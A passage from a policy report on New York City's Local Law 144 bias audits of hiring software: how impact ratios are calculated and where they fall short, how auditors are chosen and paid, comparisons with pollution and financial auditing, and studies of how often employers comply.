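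The same could happen to New York's new office. Its six budgeted employees will also have to answer complaints and write standards, but suppose they only did assessments, and each assessment took one person three months. They would finish 24 a year. The city's list grew by 31 tools in 2025, so at that rate the office would fall behind by at least seven a year, even if it never looked at the 55 tools from the year before. If an assessment took one month, they could do 72 a year and clear the existing list in about two years.

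An office in that position can rush every review, let the queue grow, or sort the tools by risk and spend its time on a few. Sorting is the best option, because the office shouldn't spend three months reviewing a tool for podcast clips when it could be reviewing a model that ranks child protection cases. But sorting only works if the register accurately describes what each tool does, and sorting gives agencies a reason to describe their tools as harmless.

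### What has worked better

New York City gets much more out of self-reporting than New York State does. One likely reason is that the city also publishes the names of agencies that report having no tools. Each of these 39 agencies has made a certified statement that somebody can challenge, as Gutiérrez did with the Department of Buildings. The state police don't appear in the state's inventory, and neither they nor the state's technology office would tell Zou whether the police had submitted anything. Listing the agencies that report no tools takes almost no effort, and the list would be more useful if it included a short reason for each.

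Outside measurement may also help. Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, and by the time the paper came out, eight more federal bodies, including the departments of Education, Transportation and the Treasury, had published an inventory or an explanation. The researchers don't claim that their findings caused this, and some of the agencies may have been about to publish anyway. All but one of the eight were subject to a law that gives OMB more authority over their finances, which suggests that agencies respond to a central office with some power over them.

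Checking purchasing records is the easiest way to find systems missing from a register. Zou found the missing police contract in a state database, and a city could compare its register with its own contracts every year. That would still miss free software, such as the version of Gemini that drew the icon, and anything an agency built itself, such as the child protection model. To find these, an auditor would have to visit the agency and ask staff how they decide which case to look at first.

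## Specifying what an audit measures

A register can show that a tool exists but not how it treats people. Local Law 144 is the only New York City measure that prescribes a calculation for this. The formula is simple enough to work out by hand, and most of its problems come from the data auditors put into it.

### The calculation

The formula for the impact ratio depends on what the tool does. If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group scoring above the median for the whole sample. In both cases, the auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get the impact ratio.

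Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

The auditor repeats this for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race, such as Asian women. The combinations matter because a tool can disadvantage Black women even if it treats men and women alike overall, and Black and white applicants alike overall.

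In a worked example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, women have an impact ratio of 0.979 and every racial group has at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. However, the tool selected seven of only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. In practice, this mostly affects Indigenous applicants. *Null Compliance* found that the audits its researchers collected left out 20% of impact ratios under this provision.

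### A rule of thumb with no pass mark

The women's ratio in the first example is exactly 0.8, the cutoff in the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws against job discrimination.

One weakness of the rule is that it doesn't account for sample size. Suppose a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,250 of 10,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.85, which is above the threshold, but a gap of 750 people is very unlikely to have arisen by chance. With only 17 people, a single decision can move the ratio across the threshold.

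Local Law 144 does not set this threshold or any other, though an employer with a low ratio may be breaking a different law. Even in a federal discrimination case, a low ratio is not enough to prove the claim. The applicant has to show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the applicant can reply that an equally effective alternative would do less harm.

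A bias audit is relevant only to the first of these steps. The city's formula doesn't measure whether high scorers do the job better. A program that gave every applicant a random number would have impact ratios close to 1 but be useless for hiring. A typing test might have a ratio of 0.7 and still be a lawful way to choose typists.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines containing the rule were unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The following month OPM, the federal personnel office, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. In October the EEOC's plan to rescind them was under White House review, according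 to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But disparate-impact law is set by statute, so private plaintiffs could still sue after a rescission, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out.

New York's formula would survive too, because the city wrote it into its own rule. The categories are less secure because they come from the federal workforce report, the EEO-1, which the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish. If the report is abolished, the city will probably have to write its own list.

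The federal lawyers' argument also bears on whether an audit law should have a pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.79 could reach 0.8 by moving a few people forward because of their race, which would itself be discrimination. The opinion cites the Supreme Court case that New Haven's fire department lost after throwing out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. A duty to publish puts less pressure on employers than a ban below 0.8 would, but it also lets them ignore a ratio of 0.3. A law could instead make a low ratio trigger a closer study of whether the tool predicts job performance and whether a less harmful tool would work as well, so that the employer has to respond to the ratio but doesn't have to reach a target.

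### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of what employers published under the law. The six researchers tried to collect every bias audit that became public between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and auditors' websites. They repeated their searches over 18 months and compared their list with those of other researchers.

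The researchers found 44 reports. A single report can cover several tools or types of job, so they counted each tool and position separately, which gave 116 audits. None was only about promotion. Some employers overwrote the old audit by posting the new year's at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They dropped one report because it disappeared before they had preserved it properly.

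| What the researchers found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use that they could identify | 86% |
| No job or position that they could identify | 62% |

The ratios below 0.8 all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not from comparisons by sex alone. Of the sets of comparisons, 23% included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The others showed no clear pattern.

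The 53% figure seems hard to reconcile with *Null Compliance*, which found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The samples differ, and so do the units counted. Suppose an audit reports 20 ratios, excluding those for the groups with the highest rates, and each has an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8. The chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. (Ratios within one audit aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.) A low ratio somewhere in an audit is therefore weak evidence against the tool, especially if the group is small.

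Both counts also include only published audits. Auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then did not publish it, so the published results may look better than the unpublished ones.

The ratios above 1 should be impossible, since the city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of the audits with such ratios were by DCI Consulting Group, of tools from one vendor, HireVue. DCI's way of combining data sometimes made a group with a lower rate the basis for comparison. In another audit, the auditor seems to have compared every group with the best-performing group among those that made up more than 2% of the data.

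This choice can change the result. Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 0.60, a large group has 0.50 and a third group has 0.42. The third group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the small group and 0.84 when compared with the large one. The only sign that the large group had been substituted for the small one would be the small group's own ratio of 1.2.

Some tools don't fit the formula at all. HackerRank, which sells tests for programmers, published audits of software that detects plagiarism. Being "selected" by that software means being flagged for plagiarism, so the group with the highest rate fares worst. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios, but a jobseeker reading such an audit could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

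### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that an audit can't use demographic data inferred by software. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the calculation and reports how many there were. In several audits, they far outnumbered the applicants whose details the auditor had.

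Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose a group has *a* known members, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group. The group's true rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. The group then has *a* + *x* members, still with only *s* selected. Its rate is highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected every one, which adds *x* to both numbers. So:

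*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Take a group with 100 known members, of whom the tool selected 40, plus 50 applicants of unknown group. The best group's rate is 0.5, so the published impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The group's true rate could be as low as 40/150, or 0.27, and as high as 90/150, or 0.60. Dividing both by 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. (The upper figure exceeds 1 because the calculation holds the other group's rate at 0.5. If this group's rate really were 0.60, it would be the best group and its ratio would be 1.)

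When the researchers did this for every published ratio with enough information, 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. For those ratios, the published data couldn't rule out a true value below 0.8, though the true value may have been 0.8 or higher.

The researchers call their bounds "demonstrative" because the assumption behind them is unlikely to hold. It also can't hold for every group at once, since the same 50 people can't all be men and all be women. The bounds are widest for small groups. If an audit has four known Pacific Islander applicants, two of whom the tool selected, and 50 applicants whose demographics are unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 2/54 (about 4%) to 52/54 (about 96%).

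A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the main example makes up half of the known applicants, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants belong to it. Its rate is between 40/125 and 65/125, and its impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 falls from 70% to 28%.

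Gerchick and colleagues preferred the approach that assumed least, because research on how employers collect demographic data suggested that even the milder assumption was unlikely to hold. But the headline figure depends heavily on that choice, as the drop from 70% to 28% shows. It is safer to conclude that many published ratios could be seriously wrong, and that nobody can say how many are.

### Pooled and invented data

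The city wants audits to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and 75% of the reports did. But an audit can pool records from several employers, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a bad result at one of them. Suppose a large employer's tool assesses 900 men and 900 women and selects 450 of each. A small employer uses the same tool with a different cutoff, and it selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The small employer's own impact ratio for women is 0.4. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women were selected, so both employers can publish a ratio of 0.94.

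Readers often can't tell whether an audit used pooled data. Gerchick and colleagues found "silent duplicates", identical figures that appeared more than once without explanation. The HireVue audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted seem to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling may well explain the overlap, and if so, it was allowed. But a JetBlue applicant would learn little from these figures about how JetBlue uses the tool.

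Another 16% of reports used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. (The researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.) Test data could be useful if, for example, an auditor ran the real tool on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compared the scores. Some auditors instead made up the scores with a standard random-number function. If every group's scores come from the same random process, the groups will have similar scoring rates in any large sample, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

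### The trouble with the median

Even with better data, the scoring rate can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group scores above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, 40 men and 10 women. That is 20% of the men and 5% of the women, for a ratio of 0.25.

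The audit would be accurate and still miss the disparity, because employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. The formula can also mislead when scores form two clusters, one high and one low. Holistic AI, which later audited tools under the law, warned about this in its comments on the draft rule, posted on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's website. The median can fall in or near the gap between the clusters, in which case the scoring rate shows who is in the upper cluster but not the differences within either one.

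### Breaking the rule and following it

Better enforcement would fix some of these problems, but others appear in audits that follow the rule exactly.

| Problem in published audits | Does the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Selection rates that don't match the counts in the same table | Yes, apart from rounding |
| No date of first use | Yes for employers, though vendors have no duty to publish |
| No count of applicants of unknown sex or race | Yes |
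| Comparison with a group that doesn't have the highest rate | Usually, but the wording is unclear if the top group is under 2% of the data |
| Sex or race unknown for most applicants | No, if the summary gives the number |
| Pooled data that hide one employer's results | No, if that employer contributed records or is new to the tool |
| Random test data | No, if real data are too few and the summary explains the source |
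| Data from the same period two years running | No |
| A median that differs from the employer's cutoff | No, the rule requires the median |

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems to rule-breaking. Missing dates of first use look like the most widespread violation, but the 86% figure probably overstates it because some of the reports came from vendors, and an employer may put the date on a different page from its audit.

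The items in the second half of the table are more serious, because even an inspector who checked every employer in the city would have no grounds to object to them. But the consumer department wrote the provisions on pooling, test data and the median, so it could change them by amending its own rule, without waiting for the council.

Companies have described these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, presented its results on a dashboard that used green, yellow and red, and every result was green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when the sex or race of most applicants was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had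 failed a tool.

### In defence of a simple ratio

The city's formula has several advantages. An auditor can calculate it from a spreadsheet, so it should cost little, and employers don't have to reveal how their software works. It also follows the method in the federal guidelines, which many employers already knew. Because every auditor is supposed to calculate the same thing, outsiders can compare tools. Gerchick and colleagues would have found it very hard to analyse 116 audits if each auditor had used a different measure.

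The formula is also only a minimum. The consumer department's guidance lets auditors add explanations of the data or the calculations, so a simple legal requirement doesn't prevent a thorough audit. But nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law required. An employer that buys an audit to comply with the law has little reason to pay for more.

Some supporters of hiring software object that even this much is unfair when human recruiters face no audit. A commenter on the draft rule, who gave his name as Tim, described recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds and decide on instinct, without recording a reason. He is right that a test score leaves a better record than a hunch. But calculating the impact ratio takes only the number of people who applied and the number who moved forward, so an employer could calculate it for its human recruiters too, even if they record no reasons.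 Readers could then compare the software with the recruiters.

Several of Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations would keep the simple ratio but make it more informative. Auditors would have to publish uncertainty bounds for missing data and calculate the rates for applicants of unknown sex or race. This would take very little work, because the employer already knows what the tool did with those applicants.

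In the earlier example, suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50 applicants whose race is unknown and rejected 30. The group's selection rate is lowest if all 30 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the 20 selected do, which gives 40/130, or 0.31. It is highest if only the 20 selected applicants belong to it, which gives 60/120, or 0.50. Using these outcomes narrows the possible range of the impact ratio from between 0.53 and 1.2 to between 0.62 and 1.0, without guessing anyone's race.

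The researchers want auditors of scoring tools to measure disparities across the whole range of scores, in ways that reflect how employers use the scores. An auditor who has the scores can easily repeat the calculation at an employer's real cutoff. This is harder with data pooled from several employers because each may use a different cutoff, so the auditor would also have to explain whose data they combined and how. Publishing each employer's results separately would address this problem more directly, but small employers would have small samples.

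Audits are also hard to compare. A jobseeker who wants to compare two employers must find both audits and then work out whether they used the same kind of data. The researchers propose a standard, machine-readable format that includes the tool's version, the date it was first used and the period the data cover. Employers would send each audit to the city, which would keep all of them, old and new, on one public page.

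The researchers also want clear guidelines for auditors' overall verdicts, so that "passed" means the same thing in every report. This is harder, because auditors would all have to apply the same standard, and lawmakers have avoided setting one.

Other recommendations would make audits more expensive. Covering age, disability and pregnancy would be hard because data is scarce, as Raghavan told the council. Deeper access to the software would let auditors look for the cause of a low ratio, but vendors would have to cooperate. Gerchick and colleagues accept that many of their proposals would be difficult to carry out. The bounds, the employer's real cutoff and the standard format are the best places to start, since they mostly use information that employers and their vendors already have.

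## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

Local Law 144 sets the formula for a bias audit but gives auditors a lot of choice over the data, so the published ratios depend partly on who the auditor is and what they stand to gain. The city regulates auditors much more loosely than it regulates the calculation.

### How an employer gets an audit

An employer that needs an audit picks an auditor, agrees a fee and supplies the hiring records. If the software vendor holds those records, the employer or the auditor has to ask for them. Vendors can also commission audits, and five of the 19 published audits that Groves and colleagues found before their interviews came from vendors. Groves and colleagues point out that nobody has to send an audit to the city.

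The city's independence rule bars auditors with a stake in the tool, the employer or the vendor, so a vendor's shareholder can't audit that vendor's software. But the rule doesn't mention the audit fee, the prospect of another fee next year, or consulting work for the same client.

Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that some employers did a few early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. The final rule clearly forbids this because those staff work for the employer, but the city had no routine way to detect it.

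Auditors need no qualification, and no public body licenses them or reviews their audits. The interviewees cited backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. One firm followed an international standard for assurance work and draft criteria from another organisation in the study.

The market is small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors behind the 44 reports they collected. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports and BABL AI produced 16%, so these three firms accounted for more than half. These shares cover only published reports and could change if unpublished audits were included.

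### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations to people they found through published audits, their own contacts and interviewees' recommendations, and interviewed 17. Some auditors with published work declined. An auditor who cut corners would have had good reason to decline, so the interviews are better evidence of the obstacles auditors faced than of how often they misbehaved.

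The biggest obstacle was getting data. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and said they had to be aggressive to get the records. Two others said confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and often gave auditors only a controlled view of part of a database.

Some employers also made audits difficult. Some were "frugal" with data until the first results suggested a problem, then gave full access, perhaps hoping that more records would improve the figures. Others had never asked applicants about sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women. Auditors also said that people still guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, although the city forbids it.

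The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some helped companies prepare for an audit, some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, and some advised clients on reducing bias. The researchers list two as certifiers, who confirm that an audit was done properly, but both also carried out audits themselves. Two who did preparatory work refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should give a verdict and no advice. Others saw no conflict in giving both.

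Two of the interviewees said that advice pays better than the audit. *Holistic AI*, the company's entry in a UK government catalogue of assurance techniques, describes the New York audit as part of a package with a monitoring dashboard, an internal report and continuing help to detect and reduce bias. Such help may well do more for applicants than a table of ratios, and one auditor argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. But selling advice also gives the auditor more income to lose if the client is unhappy.

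Auditors also have to compete with any firm willing to be lenient. One interviewee said that the city's guidance hardly mentioned sampling, so an auditor in bad faith could easily pick rows of data "that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, and the study gives no example of a client leaving for a more lenient firm. But an employer comparing two quotes would find it hard to tell the careful firm from the careless one, and might prefer the careless one even if it could.

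Better evidence of this pressure comes from another market in New York State, vehicle emissions testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, and a garage that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer.

### Why the client's money matters

An auditor under Local Law 144 depends on a client who chose the firm, can replace it next year, and may not like the result. If the auditor makes the result look better than it is, nobody is likely to find out. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that being chosen and paid by the audited party has compromised auditors in other fields, and that AI audits risk repeating the mistake.

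Suppose an auditor expects to earn $50,000 from a client over the next few years, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor $20,000 on average. If a lenient report has a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $1 million to outweigh the gain from leniency. If the chance is 20%, a penalty above $100,000 is enough. Where nobody rechecks audits, the chance of discovery is close to zero and hardly any penalty would be large enough.

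Most auditors presumably care about more than money, and a firm with a reputation for accuracy may win clients who want a credible audit. Clients also have less reason to want leniency than in many other fields, because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. A low impact ratio is still embarrassing, though, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might use it.

Employers haven't visibly shopped around for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 counterparts for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of them had the same auditor. Employers may not care much about the result, or they may have been happy with what they got and had no reason to switch.

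### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of whether payment by the client corrupts audits comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on the test, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

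Gujarat's rules for auditors were far stricter than New York's. Auditors needed technical degrees and recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit. When independent teams measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings exceeded that limit.

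The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random
- they paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund
- engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half

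Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reforms cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group. Because these were the same firms working under different incentives, the result can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The difference in average emissions also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers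 had good reason to think the extreme readings were real.

The most polluting plants had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and recheckers might eventually collude. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted their findings within Indian government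 agencies and at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Inspecting the accountants

American financial regulation is less drastic. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies to choose and pay their own auditors but put those auditors under a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. As Duflo and colleagues describe it, this private non-profit corporation decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. It also inspects some of each audit firm's work, every year for the largest firms. The act restricts the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, wanted companies to have to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't require that.

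Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) looks at foreign auditors of US-listed companies and compares those the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because the countries weren't chosen at random and a warning is only an indirect sign of a good audit.

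Two decades of inspection haven't made auditors reliable either. The board reported that 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% a year earlier. It targets riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspection also works badly if auditors know which audits will be inspected. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and reworked the files beforehand. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

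The board is also politically weaker than it was. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, but the final law left the board in place.

### Auditing without a pollution meter

Groves and colleagues want algorithm auditors to have an equivalent of the accounting board. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published *Code & conduct* (2024) as a policy companion to the interviews. The paper proposes a body that would certify auditors, check their work and keep a public register of them. The proposal would also separate firms that prepare clients for an audit from firms that carry it out.

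A register would at least keep out people with no relevant skills. But Gujarat certified its auditors and many still made up their readings, so certification probably won't do much unless somebody also checks the work. The same doubt applies to a profession that regulates itself. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) looks at how to professionalise AI auditing without waiting for governments, which are losing interest in new AI rules. Shared standards would help conscientious auditors, but clients could still prefer lenient ones.

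Rechecking is harder for hiring software than for a chimney, though how much harder depends on what the checker wants to know.

| Part of the audit | Can a second auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic | Yes, from the same file |
| Which months, jobs and employers the data cover | Yes, with access to the full records |
| Applicants' sex and race | Only partly, because missing answers stay missing |
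| Whether the tool is fair | Not conclusively, because experts disagree about what fairness requires |

The arithmetic in a hiring-tool audit is easier to check than a smoke reading. Smoke changes from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings from the same chimney, but two auditors with the same hiring records should get exactly the same ratio. The records themselves are harder to check. The Gujarat teams could take their own samples, whereas a second auditor in New York would have to ask the same vendor for the same file. If the vendor had left out a month with unfavorable results, both auditors would miss it. For a recheck to be useful, the second auditor therefore needs a legal right to draw records directly from the vendor's system.

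A regulator could also test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For hiring software, the city could give auditors invented records that hide a known disparity, such as a difference in how the tool treats men and women that appears among the top scorers but not at the median. An auditor who missed it would need retraining or removal from the register. This would test competence better than honesty, because an auditor might recognise the test and take more care than usual.

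Rechecks needn't cost much at New York's current scale. Rechecking a fifth of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found would mean about nine audits in 16 months.

Random assignment and central payment should carry over more easily because they don't depend on having a meter. The city would collect a fee from each employer, set high enough to pay for proper work, and choose the auditor at random from a register. It would have to exclude firms that already advised the employer or its vendor, which could be awkward when three firms do most of the work. Assignments of more than one year, which Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits, would also make sense here because auditors need time to learn a complicated system.

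The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. It could reward an auditor whose ratios matched a second calculation, but not one who investigated problems the formula leaves out. An auditor who discovered that blind applicants couldn't complete a test might lose money if the bonus depended on agreeing with a checker who had only recalculated the ratios. For work that takes judgement, an inspector would do better to read the auditor's files and ask why the auditor chose that data and what they did about the gaps, much as the accounting board does.

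None of these remedies would affect an employer that never commissions an audit. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of plants in the reformed group submitted no report, even though the regulator could close a plant for this. The rate in the comparison group wasn't significantly different. New York also doesn't currently know which employers owe an audit, so it couldn't assign them auditors until it found out.

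## Detecting violations and enforcing the law

New York City has no list of the employers that owe a bias audit, so anyone who wants to know whether employers obey Local Law 144 has to check them individually. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers. They found very few audits but could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, has rarely tried to find out.

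### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* drew a random sample from a pool of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the 100 top-ranked internship providers, and employers found in a pilot search for audits. Students with an hour of training spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They visited 19 web pages on average when looking for an audit report. About half of the documents they flagged as possible audits were neither audits nor notices to candidates, and the study excluded these.

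| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had both an audit and a notice that met the law's requirements as the researchers understood them. The count of notices is probably too low, because the students didn't apply for jobs and so couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. The count of audits may overstate compliance, since the sample could include employers that the researchers already knew had posted one. In 2025, researchers also reported finding audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 firms.

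### Null compliance

The researchers found no audit for 95% of the employers, but because of null compliance, a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website.

| Reason | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
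| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and keeps it private to reduce its legal risk | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, since the law requires a conspicuous summary |

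If N of the 391 employers owed an audit, and the 18 with reports were all among them, the share of covered employers without a report is 1 − 18/N. No employer is in violation if N is 18, half of the covered employers are if N is 36, and 90% are if N is 180. The share reaches 95% only if the law covers at least 360 of the 391.

Even the 18 employers that posted audits may not all have been required to. One included a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool. Companies sometimes do more than a law requires because they are cautious or want a good reputation.

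Knowing how many companies use hiring software wouldn't show how many complied either, because the city's rule exempts a tool whose score counts for less than another criterion. Fleischer-Black reports that, according to studies, about 75% of large companies use such software. If that held for the 267 employers with jobs in New York, about 200 would use it, and 14 reports would amount to 7%. But if only one user in ten had a covered tool, 20 employers would need an audit, and 14 reports would mean that 70% had complied. Calculating the compliance rate would require knowing how many employers rely on their software heavily enough for the law to apply, which depends on what recruiters do with the scores.

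### Why employers post nothing

Consumer Reports, which worked on the study, emailed employers to ask whether the researchers had missed anything, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs because of the law. These replies are weak evidence, since an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to answer. They are also hard to check because, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, nobody outside the company would learn if a hiring manager relied mostly on the software.

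Lawyers helped employers reach this conclusion, and some of their readings of the law were easier to defend than others. One could reasonably ask how many "knockout" questions, such as one that rejects anyone without a required licence, a program can combine before it becomes the main factor in a decision. A lawyer told Fleischer-Black that some companies may also have read the duty to publish the audit as a duty to show it only to active candidates. That reading is much harder to defend, because the statute requires the summary to be on the employer's website.

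Employers may also fear that somebody will use a published ratio to sue them, which could explain why some paid for an audit and never posted it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although it may have just stopped using the tool. But in 2023 the snack company Frito-Lay published a ratio of 0.62, and the insurer The Hartford published some as low as 0.33, for groups of fewer than ten candidates.

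Ignorance of the law is the least convincing explanation for large companies. The city held two rounds of public comment on its rules, and one online hearing crashed because so many people joined. But a small firm that rents its screening software could easily have missed this.

The rule exempts so many uses of a tool that many audits are probably missing because the law doesn't require them, more than for any other reason. But the explanations overlap, because a lawyer who worries about a lawsuit has a good reason to read the definition narrowly, and the client can then sincerely say that the law doesn't apply.

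### The state audit of the city's enforcement

The department can ask employers questions that students can't, but it has mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about Local Law 144 (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job from the administration that enacted the law, and took an "education-first approach".

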